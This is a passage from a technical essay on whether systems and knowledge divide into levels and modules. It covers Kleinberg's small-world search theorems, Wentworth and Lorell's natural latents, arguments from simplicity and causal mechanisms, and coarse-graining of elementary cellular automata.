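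The theorem also takes the groups as given, but anyone studying an unfamiliar system has to find them first. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, notes that the interaction tables of real systems are often far from block form, and proposes splitting them by the order of magnitude of the interactions. No known method is fast in every case. Even for linear systems, it is NP-hard to tell whether the variables can be combined into a smaller set that evolves on its own.

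### Clues and labels

Simon has another example that is closer to searching. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so there are 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. The number of combinations is the same, but the burglar can now hear when one dial is correct, whatever the positions of the others.

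The labels in a catalogue can do the same for a reader. Six levels of ten choices each were enough for the million items in the warehouse. Six levels of 20 choices each can distinguish 64 million articles, more than enough for the roughly seven million in the English Wikipedia.

This calculation assumes that the reader can always tell the right branch from its label. If a reader has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right branch at each level, the chance of choosing correctly at all six is only 53 per cent. Vague labels can still be very useful, though. A reader who can always narrow the choice to two branches, including the right one, has at most 2⁶ = 64 articles to check.

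### Kleinberg's theorem

People can also search without a catalogue, by following links from one item to the next. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people in Nebraska to get a letter to a stranger in Massachusetts by passing it to someone they knew on first-name terms, who would do the same. The letters that arrived had taken between five and six steps on average. People face much the same task in games where they must get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links.

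In *The Small-World Phenomenon* (2000), Jon Kleinberg pointed out two surprises in Milgram's result. Short chains of acquaintances exist, and people can find them although they know hardly any of the network. Networks can have short chains that nobody could find with so little knowledge of the network.

In Kleinberg's model, people live on a grid of n rows and n columns. Each knows the neighbours one step away and has one distant acquaintance, chosen at random. The chance that this is a particular person at distance d is proportional to 1/dʳ. When r = 0, distance makes no difference, and as r grows the acquaintances live closer and closer. Whoever holds the letter knows where the target lives and where their own acquaintances live, but does not know the distant acquaintances of people whom the letter hasn't reached. Up to constant factors, the average number of steps is

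- at least n^((2−r)/3) when r is less than 2, whatever method people use;
- at most (log n)² when r = 2, if people always pass the letter to the acquaintance nearest the target;
- at least n^((r−2)/(r−1)) when r is greater than 2, whatever method people use.

The inverse square works because it spreads the acquaintances evenly over all scales of distance. There are about four times as many people between 200 and 400 steps away as between 100 and 200, but each is about a quarter as likely to be the acquaintance. A person is therefore about equally likely to have an acquaintance in either ring, and the same holds for every doubling of the distance. Wherever the letter is, the next link has roughly a 1 in log n chance of at least halving the remaining distance. About log n halvings bring the letter to the target, and each takes about log n steps.

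When r = 0, chains of a few steps still connect almost everyone, but the links give no guidance for finding those chains. A random link has a probability of only about n^(−2/3) of landing in the region within n^(2/3) steps of the target in every direction, so the letter takes about n^(2/3) steps to reach someone with such a link. If it enters the region without one, it has to pass from neighbor to neighbor from the edge to the target, which also takes about n^(2/3) steps.

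When r is greater than 2, the links are too short to carry a letter across the grid quickly. For r = 3, a letter that has been passed on √n times has probably not reached any link much longer than √n, and crossing a grid of width n takes about √n steps of that length.

The theorem is about how search times grow with the size of the network, and it can be of little use for a network of a given size. On a grid of a million people (n = 1,000), both (log₂ n)² and n^(2/3) are about 100. On a grid of a trillion people, they are about 400 and 10,000. For r = 1.9, however, the lower bound is n^(1/30), which is only about 1.6 even on the larger grid. The constants in Kleinberg's proof are also so large that, on grids of up to about 1.5 billion people, the upper bound for r = 2 is longer than an average walk across the grid without any distant links.

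Kleinberg's *Small-World Phenomena and the Dynamics of Information* applies the same idea to topics. It replaces the grid with a tree of subjects in which every branch divides into b smaller ones and the web pages are at the tips. If the smallest branch that contains two pages has height h, the chance of a link between them is proportional to b^(−αh), so a page on algorithms is more likely to link to one on machine learning than to one on opera. When α = 1, a searcher who follows links needs about log n steps. Any other exponent makes the search far slower in a large enough network. A branch of height h has bʰ pages, so α = 1 again spreads the links evenly over all levels.

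The number of links each page needs grows as (log n)², where n is the number of pages. For seven million pages, that is about 500 links per page if the constant factor is 1. The branches of the tree only determine which pages link to which. The searcher never visits them but has to know the tree and where the target belongs in it.

### Hubs and hyperbolic geometry

Everyone in Kleinberg's grid has about the same number of acquaintances, whereas in most real networks a few hubs have very many links and most members have few. The method also depends on the perfect grid. It fails if people live at random positions instead, because at every step there is a fixed chance that no acquaintance is nearer to the target (Bringmann, Keusch and colleagues, 2016, *Greedy Routing and the Algorithmic Small-World Phenomenom*).

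*Navigability of Complex Networks* (2007) proposes that many real networks have a hidden space in which similar members lie close together, and which could guide a search. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Complex Networks* (Krioukov, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2010) argues that this space is hyperbolic, so the room in it grows exponentially with distance. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 on a flat plane and about 69,000 on a standard hyperbolic plane. The number of branches in a tree also multiplies from level to level, so trees fit into hyperbolic space with little distortion, which is generally not possible in flat space.

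Hubs lie near the centre of this space, and direction corresponds to subject or kind. Someone who always moves to the linked member nearest the target tends to go inward to a hub, turn towards the right subject, and then go outward to smaller and smaller members.

Krioukov and colleagues tested this method in simulated networks of 10,000 members with an average of 6.5 links each. When the hubs were as large as those of the Internet, 99.92 per cent of searches succeeded, and every successful search took a shortest possible path. In networks that had hubs but no geometry, the success rate never rose above 40 per cent, because there was no information about which link to follow from the largest hub. In completely random networks, it was 0.17 per cent. The searchers had an ideal map, since they used the same coordinates that the simulation had used to create the links.

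Bringmann and colleagues proved a theorem for a wider class of networks, which includes the hyperbolic ones and allows random positions. The chance of success does not shrink towards zero as the network grows, and a successful search takes about

2 log log n / |log(β − 2)|

steps, where n is the number of members and β, between 2 and 3, describes how rare large hubs are. For seven million members and β = 2.5, this comes to about eight. The searcher needs only rough values for the positions of neighbours and for how well connected they are. Some searches fail because they get very close to the target but find no link to it, and a searcher who is allowed to backtrack sensibly can always get there if any path exists. Many of Milgram's letters failed as well, and only about 30 per cent arrived.

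A searcher doesn't have to know which members are hubs. In *Geometric Routing in Geometric Inhomogeneous Random Graphs*, Chiu, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) proved that a searcher can find paths of the same length using positions alone, provided that long links between two minor members are rare. Long links then mostly lead to hubs, so a searcher who always moves to the linked member nearest the target passes through hubs anyway. The theorem guarantees a fixed chance of success at every network size, but that chance may be low.

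### Overlapping groups

All this may seem to depend on an unrealistically neat world. In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander argued that planners fail when they divide a city into separate districts and subdivisions. Such a division is a tree, in which two groups either share nothing or one lies entirely inside the other, but real groups overlap. At a street corner in Berkeley, a newspaper rack formed one group with the drugstore behind it and another with the traffic light in front, where people read the headlines while they waited to cross. A planner divided Middlesbrough in England into 29 neighbourhoods, but in the one that Alexander maps, the areas served by the schools, clubs and post office matched neither the neighbourhood nor one another. Twenty elements can form at most 19 groups of two or more in a tree, but more than a million if groups can overlap.

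Alexander also suspected that people see trees where there are none because trees are easier to keep in mind. *A city is not a semilattice either* (Harary and Rockey, 1976) disputed some of Alexander's arguments and the alternative structure he recommended, but overlap itself is common. An article on Galileo, for example, belongs under physics, Italian history and the history of the Catholic Church.

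Overlap is only a small problem for a catalogue, which can list the article in all three places. If every Wikipedia article had three entries, there would be 21 million entries, and six levels of 20 choices each would still be enough to hold them.

Searching by links doesn't need a tree either. In his second paper, Kleinberg extends the result to groups that may overlap, such as towns, professions and families, under two conditions. First, group sizes must not drop too suddenly: anyone in a group of 1,000 must also belong to a smaller group within it, of at least 500, say. Second, a person's small groups must together contain few people. If Maria belongs to many groups of up to 100 people, for example, those groups might include no more than 300 different people in total. When the chance of a link is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group two people share, a searcher who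 knows the groups needs about log n steps, given enough links per person. Each link leads to a group that still contains the target but is smaller than the previous one by some fixed factor.

Alexander wrote that "a garbage can is full of overlap" and that a city needs the right kind, though he could not draw an example. Kleinberg's conditions define the right kind of overlap precisely for search. They rule out a world in which every possible set of people is a group, because each person would then share a group of two with everyone else, and these pairs would together include the whole population.

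Overlap can do much more damage to near-decomposability. In the Markov chain, for example, all the links between the two blocks can be replaced with one square, C, that belongs equally to both. From an A square, the token then moves to A1, A2 or C with probability 1/3 each, and from a B square to B1, B2 or C in the same way. From C it moves to any of the five squares with probability 1/5 each. The gap between the blocks now shrinks by a third at every step and halves in less than two steps instead of 17. Three numbers, for A, B and C, still summarise the chain, but nobody can study one block for long while ignoring the other. Consumption has a similar role in Simon's economy. A body of knowledge with many strongly shared parts could therefore be like the sudoku, easy to search but hard to understand in parts.

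### Conditions and real systems

These theorems show that a certain structure is enough for separate study or fast search, but usually not that it is necessary. Kleinberg describes an overlapping-group network with the wrong exponent in which search is still fast, because the groups happen to reproduce the links of a network that already has short paths. A system that fails one of the conditions may therefore still be navigable for another reason.

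The theorems also can't show that a particular system has the structure they assume. *Navigating ultrasmall worlds in ultrashort time* (2008) calls it "a conjecture" that real networks in general have hidden spaces behind them, though it reports evidence for the Internet and some social networks. A map reconstructed from the links is also less reliable than the true coordinates in a simulation. According to *Hyperbolic network embedding via dimensional annealing and Barnes--Hut approximation* (2026), greedy search works only if the reconstructed positions are accurate enough that moving closer on the map usually means moving closer in the network. Researchers can check the assumptions about Wikipedia by measuring its links, but for a trained neural network they first have to decide what counts as a part, a link and a distance.

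## Arguments that the physical world divides into levels and parts

The theorems do not show whether the physical world has the structure they assume. Simon believed it does, mainly because of familiar examples. Ruthenis argues for a similar belief from the fact that people can understand the world at all.

### From human understanding to the structure of the world

*Research Agenda* starts from the observation that people understand organisms and economies by chunking them. Each step is "locally simple", meaning simple for someone who has already taken the earlier steps. Because this works well in daily life and in science, Ruthenis infers that the world itself must have a matching structure, regardless of what kind of mind looks for it. In such a structure, each level records once what the parts below it have in common. Ruthenis therefore expects a good enough compressor, given enough varied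 data, to recover the structure.

Being solvable in simple steps is a weaker requirement than being divisible into modules. To find whether a million binary digits contain an odd or even number of 1s, a person can read them in order and keep track of one bit, flipping it at every 1. Each step is easy given the result of the one before, but the answer depends on every digit, so the person can't skip any. Long proofs can be similar, if line 900 uses results scattered through the first 899. Ruthenis's examples, such as one company in an economy, do involve modules.

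Inferring the structure of the world from people's success in understanding it is open to Simon's worry that familiar examples are a biased sample. Success also depends on what people ask. Temperature and pressure are enough to answer most questions about the air in a room, but no summary of that kind reveals whether the number of molecules is odd or even, which nobody wants to know.

The inference still has some force. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead from the positions, motions and masses of a few bodies, ignoring almost everything else in the universe. No method of thinking could do that if everything else mattered. Human success is therefore good evidence that the world divides well for many of the questions people ask. This conclusion is narrower than Ruthenis's, but it is enough to explain why encyclopedias work.

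The last step, from compression to levels, has an exception. Two coin tosses can be recorded as two digits, each 0 or 1, with a third digit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three digits are independent, so no pair shares information that a higher level could record. But the three together contain only two bits of information, so a compressor would save a bit by leaving one digit out. Information theorists call this kind of dependence synergistic. The first technical problem in Ruthenis's agenda is to split data into unique, redundant and synergistic components. A good compressor would have to exploit all the synergy in its data, even if that synergy wasn't organized into levels.

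### Knowledge that experts cannot explain

Ruthenis regards the human mind as proof that a powerful world-model can be readable, because people can inspect their own. One commenter on the agenda thought that people can't do this in most domains, at least if they are competent and experienced. For example, English speakers immediately hear that "the red big ball" is wrong, but few can state the grammatical rule.

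Ruthenis replied that every concept people reason with, such as "cat" or "tree", is a part of their world-model that they can retrieve and use. People have to reverse-engineer their instincts and can't break most concepts down into basic operations, but their conscious knowledge includes all of science and technology.

The commenter answered this well by pointing out that science is a collective effort, so it accumulates mainly the steps that one person can explain to another. Researchers often can't explain the steps that happen in their own minds, such as sensing which problem is promising. Science is therefore readable partly because of how scientists pass it on, and we can infer little from its readability about the rest of what they know.

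But knowledge that its owner can't explain may still have parts. People can't describe how they recognise a face, but that doesn't mean the process is one inseparable whole. Introspection is weak evidence either way. The objection is a stronger argument against the hope that a readable model could match the best unreadable ones. The commenter guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a world-model taken from OpenAI's future GPT-10 and made as readable as a person's own would be about as useful as GPT-6.

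### Natural latents

Ruthenis draws on John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on "natural abstractions" for a definition of levels that doesn't depend on human minds. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when one observer can be sure of translating a concept into another observer's terms. Two observers may agree on every prediction and still explain what they see with different hidden variables, called latents. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a latent for someone who observes only molecules.

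Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The shared colour of two cards can be an exact example of a natural latent. A dealer secretly tosses a coin, then draws a random red card from each of two packs if it lands heads, or a random black card from each if it lands tails. Either card reveals the colour, and for someone who already knows the colour, seeing that one card is the seven of hearts doesn't help in guessing the other.

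The central theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent mediates, then the two observations, X₁ and X₂, are independent once its value is fixed. If Alice's latent is redundant, the value she works out from X₁ must always equal the value she works out from X₂. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's value also fixes Alice's.

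If Alice's latent is natural, she can therefore translate it into Bob's terms, whatever latent he uses, as long as his explains the connection between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents give her this guarantee. Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent, since it trivially explains its own connection with the second, or he could use the second. For her latent to be translatable in both cases, Alice must be able to work it out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

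The guarantee holds in one direction. In the card game, Bob might think in terms of the exact card from the first pack. Alice can work out the colour from his card, but she can't work out his card from the colour. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The theorem gives a precise sense in which a concept can belong to the data and not just to the person using it, but it doesn't show that such concepts are common. Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent does not always exist, even approximately. For example, a father's height and his son's are correlated, but only trivial facts can be determined exactly from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone. As evidence that people do share concepts, they mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings. But babies also have the same kind of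 brain as the adults who teach them, which might explain the agreement just as well.

Alice and Bob must also agree beforehand on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. Ruthenis treats this as a separate and largely unsolved problem, because the low-level parts that correspond to a high-level thing can change from one moment to the next. For example, the text on a news site's front page describes different events every day, and the light-sensitive cells in an eye respond to a different object whenever the eye moves.

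### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for error and measure it in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. In their example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, the bias (the chance of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

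The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the two batches are independent for anyone who knows it. The majority result is nearly redundant, because it is almost always the same in both batches. The batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has about a 6 per cent chance. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The general theorem limits the error to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. So someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a more careful proof halves this limit.

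The majority result is easy to translate, but it isn't a natural latent. A batch with 900 heads and a batch with 510 have the same majority, and they lead to very different predictions for the next batch. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information in total. A more detailed summary explains more of this but is harder to work out from one batch:

| Summary | Uncertainty after seeing one batch | Shared information left unexplained |
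|---|---|---|
| Majority in the first batch | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Bias, rounded down to a tenth | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Exact bias | unlimited | none |

Longer batches don't remove this trade-off. They make the rounded bias more certain, but they also reveal the bias in finer detail, so the information the rounded figure leaves out grows by nearly half a bit each time batch length doubles. Whether an error of one bit matters depends on what the summary is for. Errors can also add up across levels. If each level leaves 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the next, ten levels can leave 0.6 bits.

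Whether a quantity is redundant also depends on how the data is grouped. One roll of a die gives almost no information about the die's bias, so the bias is far from redundant across single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, each of which gives a good estimate of the bias.

They also expect approximate natural latents in systems that mix quickly inside regions they seldom leave. The four-square chain that illustrated near-decomposability is one such system. Let X₁ be the token's starting square, with each square equally likely, and X₂ its square some steps later. The starting block meets the mediation condition exactly, because both squares in a block give the same probabilities for the token's later positions. After one step, the token is still in its starting block 98 per cent of the time, so its position leaves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty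 about which block it started in. After 17 steps, that uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and the starting block is a poor natural latent. High-level descriptions of this kind work for a limited time, which is longer when the links between blocks are weaker.

### Independent causal mechanisms

Natural latents concern what parts have in common. Another argument for divisibility concerns the processes that produce the parts. Many researchers who study causation assume that nature's mechanisms are independent, so that knowing how one of them works gives no information about the others. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity in 2010. If P is the joint probability distribution of the variables X₁ to Xₙ, and each variable depends on its direct causes, then up to a constant

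K(P) = K(P(X₁ | causes of X₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)).

The shortest description of the whole is then a list of separate descriptions, one for each mechanism, and describing two mechanisms together saves nothing.

For example, suppose that a machine has a fault on 20 per cent of days, and that its warning lamp is wrong on 10 per cent of days, whether or not there is a fault. These two numbers give a complete causal description, and knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Someone could also start from the lamp, which is lit on 26 per cent of days. There is a fault 69 per cent of the time when it is lit and 2.7 per cent of the time when it is dark. This description is just as accurate, but it needs three numbers, which are not independent because they all follow from the original two. If the machine ages and has a fault on half of all days, only one number changes in the causal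 description, while all three change in the other, to 50, 90 and 10 per cent.

The causal description is shorter only because the lamp has a single error rate. If false alarms and missed faults had unrelated rates, both descriptions would need three numbers. But a change in the machine would still alter one number in the causal description and generally all three in the other. This is a reason to store knowledge in causal form if it will be revised piece by piece.

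Janzing and Schölkopf's equation is a postulate, and it is least plausible for things that were designed or that evolved together. An engineer might choose the lamp's sensitivity to suit the frequency of faults, and then one number would give information about the other. Similarly, the parts of an organism have adapted to one another over millions of years, and training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together.

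Separate mechanisms can also produce outcomes that have to be worked out together. The rules of a hard sudoku are easy to state one at a time, but nobody can solve its boxes separately. Even if mechanisms are independent, some may be too long for anyone to understand.

### Simple laws and long histories

In a later post in the same series, Ruthenis gave a theoretical reason to expect levels. If chemistry, evolution and economics follow fairly simple laws of their own, a description of the universe's history that gives the high-level history first and then adds corrections for the details would be shorter than one that lists every detail separately. So if simpler histories are more probable, histories with levels are more probable.

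A commenter objected that this fails if the lowest-level laws are very simple. The laws and the initial state are already enough to generate everything, so for a history of T steps,

K(history) ≤ K(laws) + K(initial state) + K(T) + c.

If the laws and the initial state are both simple, the right-hand side is small. Describing cells or markets then only adds length, because the program would have produced them anyway. Ruthenis conceded that one simple moment is enough to make a whole history simple, even if everything becomes chaotic immediately afterwards.

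A simple law can still produce histories that take many bits to specify. A short program can print every string of a million binary digits, but a program that prints only a particular one usually needs about a million bits. The universe may be similar. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all possible outcomes occur in different branches, and Ruthenis considers the possibility that the whole set of branches grew from a very simple state. The bits would then be needed to specify which branch an observer is in. An encyclopedia records facts about one branch, such as the heights of mountains and the dates of kings, so it can be long even if the laws of physics are simple.

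Ruthenis's main reply was that the initial state may need more bits as the history gets longer. A simple example is a binary number between 0 and 1 that loses its first digit after the point at every step, while the rest move up one place. (In a reversible version, the baker's map, a second number stores the lost digits.) Suppose an observer can see only whether the number is below or above one half, which is the same as seeing only its first digit. This is a coarse-graining, since it replaces an endless string of digits with one of two summary states. The law is deterministic and takes one line to state, but the millionth observation depends on the millionth digit of the starting number. If those digits are random, the observations are as random as a series of coin tosses.

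The chance of moving from one summary state to another is the fraction of the detailed states in the first that lead to the second. According to *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, reversible and deterministic microscopic laws permit a Markovian coarse-graining, a grouping of detailed states into summary states in which these chances depend only on the current summary state. The second law of thermodynamics follows from that structure. Hutter and Ebtekar (2025) prove a version of the second law for the information content of individual states in systems with such a coarse-graining. So a world with deterministic laws can be random for every observer who sees only its summary states, and its observed history can contain far more information than its laws.

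Ruthenis concluded that high-level structure can save bits after all. Suppose the first eight billion digits of the starting number are enwik9, the billion-byte Wikipedia file. The observer then sees the encyclopedia digit by digit, and the shortest known description of the starting digits is the 803-million-bit program that uses the text's structure. Describing what will happen later can therefore be a short way to specify the initial state.

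The example shows that structured histories are compressible, but not that they are likely. Almost all starting numbers produce only coin tosses. If the coarse-grained laws give a history the probability P, then a code based on those laws describes it in about log₂(1/P) bits. For someone who already knows the laws, the chance that a history has a description k bits shorter than this is at most about one in 2ᵏ. Higher levels may well arise under such laws, as stars and cells have, but describing them saves hardly any bits beyond what the laws already save. Ruthenis's conclusion therefore needs a separate reason to favour simple histories over the ones that the laws make typical. The commenter noticed that any such preference leaves the simplicity of the fundamental laws unexplained. The commenter also predicted from Ruthenis's view that the exact digits of the initial state follow no short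 rule, since an ideal learner could otherwise recover them from coarse observations alone.

Early in the exchange, the commenter had suggested using the minimal sufficient statistic, which captures the regularities in the history and leaves out the noise. Ruthenis doubted that this would change much. The commenter answered that it would change a lot if the initial state were unstructured noise and the laws were simple, because the statistic would then contain only the laws, and levels would again not shorten the description.

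I think the objection defeats the attempt to derive levels from total description length, but it is a much weaker argument that levels are useless, because nobody has the initial state of the universe or the time to run its laws forward. The commenter mentioned that descriptions with several levels might score better on a measure of complexity that limits memory, and limiting time has a similar effect. An engineer who measures the temperature of a boiler can predict its pressure in seconds without knowing where any molecule is. The engineer's high-level description needs fewer bits and less work, however short the program for the universe may be.

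### Arguments from the existence of observers

Ruthenis also offers three anthropic arguments, which are based on the fact that observers exist. They rest on the assumption that every mathematically possible universe exists in some sense, and that some count for more than others. Ruthenis uses this assumption to organise ideas and doesn't ask readers to take it literally. Ruthenis's main reason for believing that the world has levels is still that it appears to have them.

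One of the three arguments is that histories with levels are simpler, and it has the difficulties described above. Another is about observers who forget most details. Two people in slightly different universes may count as the same observer again once they forget what differed. Forgetful observers would then be more common than precise ones, and they can cope only in worlds where the forgotten details seldom matter.

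The remaining argument depends least on the existence of other universes. An agent is much smaller than the world around it, so it can survive only if it can predict what it needs to from a compressed model. That requires some of the world to be at least approximately compressible. Another commenter doubted that anyone could prove this, and added that the patterns an agent exploits might look nothing like human concepts. Even if the argument is right, survival may require very little structure. A bacterium finds food by turning less often when the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and it could do that in a world that made no sense to a biologist.

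## Simulations of systems whose rules are fully known

Researchers write the rules of a simulation themselves, so they can check these arguments against a complete set of rules, which nobody has for the physical world. They can find out whether a simpler description of the system always gives the right answer and, if the system has modules, whether a method of investigation finds them.

### Computational irreducibility

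Much of this work uses cellular automata. The simplest kind is an endless row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all update together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives a 0 or a 1 for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Researchers call them the elementary rules and number them from 0 to 255.

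Some of these rules allow large shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The pattern from a random start looks chaotic, but after 2ᵏ steps a cell is 1 if and only if exactly one of the two cells 2ᵏ places away was 1 at the start. Two starting cells are therefore enough to work out a cell's value after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps.

Nobody knows a shortcut like this for rule 30, although the rule is almost as easy to state. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method of predicting it is much faster than running it. Finding such a system's state after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps. Wolfram conjectured from experiments that most automata with complex behaviour are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible systems in nature are why complex things are so hard to model,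 and others have since applied the idea to AI.

Irreducibility is difficult to prove. Wolfram (2019) offered money in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* for answers to three questions about the middle column of the pattern that rule 30 makes from a single 1. One, as Silicon UK reported, is whether the effort of computing the column's nth cell must grow at least in proportion to n. Another is whether the column ever starts repeating. It doesn't in the first billion steps, but the question was still open in September, according to *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026).

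### Coarse-graining the elementary rules

An irreducible system may still be predictable for someone who doesn't need every detail. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested this by looking for a coarse-graining of each elementary rule. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a summary, and looked for a second rule that could run on the summaries alone. If A is the original rule, B the second rule and P the step that summarises the blocks, then

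P(N steps of A from x) = one step of B from P(x)

must hold exactly for every starting row x. The summary is then a block's interface, because nothing else about a block affects the summaries of its neighbours.

In rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and summarised a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So a block is all 1s after three steps exactly when that block and both of its neighbours are all 1s now. The block summaries therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which every run of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends.

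The summary leaves out most of what rule 146 does. Two starting rows with the same summary can develop differently, and the differences can spread without limit, so the discarded details affect the future of the cells but not the future of the summary. The forecast also soon becomes uninformative. Three given cells are all 1 after ten steps only if 23 particular cells were all 1 at the start, and the chance of this in a random row is about one in eight million. The coarse rule correctly predicts that such blocks will almost disappear, but it gives no information about the smaller patterns that remain.

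Other summaries keep more of what people want to know. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives an exact coarse rule with three values. The counts omit the cars' exact positions but still show where the traffic jams are.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. They failed for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and for the 12 equivalent rules made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Wolfram classed rule 154 and its equivalents as simple, so the failures weren't limited to the rules with the most complex behaviour.

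The figure of 240 includes some trivial coarse-grainings, so it is less impressive than it looks. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if given the right starting row, and it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. It never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If a five-cell block is summarized as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every summary is 0 from the first coarse step onward. This forecast of an irreducible system is correct but gives almost no information about the system. *Prediction* (2010) overstates the result when it describes rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable" at the coarse level.

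*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) has a better example, an automaton with 14 possible values per cell that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its designers left some entries in its rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its value, they found a coarse version with four values in which nothing ever changes. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them. Irreducibility therefore doesn't make everything about a system unpredictable, though knowing which structures will last is far from understanding what the automaton is computing.

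*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to summarize a block of seven cells as one of two values. The program found 56 new pairs of rules in which one coarse-grains to the other. Many of these were again trivial, and the same 16 rules remained unresolved. Nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

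Coarse-grainings are still far more common among these rules than chance would suggest. Using blocks of two cells and a two-valued summary, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for about a third of the elementary rules. A pair of cells has four possible values, so they also tried random automata with four values per cell, and succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. They think the difference is due to the low Kolmogorov complexity of the elementary rules' tables. A table of what happens to every combination of three seven-cell blocks takes about 14.7 million bits to write out, but a short program can produce it from the eight bits of the elementary rule. In other experiments, random automata with simpler tables were also more likely to have coarse-grainings. They infer that almost all automata have one at a large enough scale, but they couldn't prove this.

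Their condition is also very strict, because a summary that works for all but one starting row counts as a failure. Physicists usually settle for approximate summaries. According to *Cellular Automata* (2026), these summaries often have to reproduce the correlations between distant cells as well as the averages.

### Models in which few combinations of parameters matter

A system can also be simpler than it looks because most of its settings hardly affect the result. Suppose one particle moves one place at every step, while a second stays where it is three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two places. Both are equally likely to move left or right. A single step is often enough to tell them apart, since the first particle never stays put. After 100 steps, the chance of being back at the start is 7.96 per cent for the first and 7.99 per cent for the second. After many steps, the result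 depends almost entirely on the average movement and the variance, which are the same for both particles.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this effect with Fisher information, which describes how easily data can reveal a change in a model's parameters. If someone changes a combination of parameters by a small amount δ, the new predictions differ from the old ones by a distance s, where

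s² = λδ².

The number λ is large for combinations that strongly affect the predictions and small for those that hardly do. If one combination's λ is a hundred times smaller than another's, measuring it to the same accuracy takes a hundred times as much data.

One of their models described a particle that could stay in place or move to any of the six nearest positions, with seven parameters giving the probability of each outcome. After one step, all seven were equally easy to measure. After several steps, the values of λ ranged over many orders of magnitude. The combinations of parameters that were easiest to measure were the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out. The remaining four combinations affected only finer details of the distribution.

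The other model was a magnet, represented as a grid of 64 by 64 atoms that each point up or down. Its 13 parameters describe the outside field and the forces between nearby atoms. Machta and colleagues set the magnet at the temperature where it is about to become magnetic and observed fewer and fewer of the atoms. Two combinations of the parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the outside field, remained about as easy to measure as before. The other combinations became harder to measure by a roughly constant factor each time the researchers reduced the number of atoms they observed.

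Machta and colleagues compared these results with models of radioactive decay, signalling in cells and a neural network. In all of them, λ fell by a roughly constant factor from one combination of parameters to the next, and in some the largest λ was at least ten billion times the smallest. So a scientist can often predict a system's overall behaviour while knowing most of its parameters very poorly.

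But a model that depends on only a few combinations of its parameters doesn't necessarily have modules. How fast the particles spread depends on all seven probabilities, so it describes the whole mechanism rather than a part. Whether a few combinations dominate also depends on what people observe. Machta and colleagues didn't find this pattern when they looked at single steps or at every atom, and they wouldn't expect it in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. In physics, a large gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations lets researchers derive the smaller model step by step, but many models in biology have no such gap.

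*Invariance before structure* (2026) applies both kinds of simplification to learning systems. It distinguishes summarising a system's states, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did, from showing that the system's behaviour depends on only a few combinations of parameters. It uses the second kind to explain why neural networks with different starting weights come to represent their inputs in similar ways. If this explanation is right, many details of an individual network's weights may be accidents that need no explanation.

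### When simulated evolution produces modules

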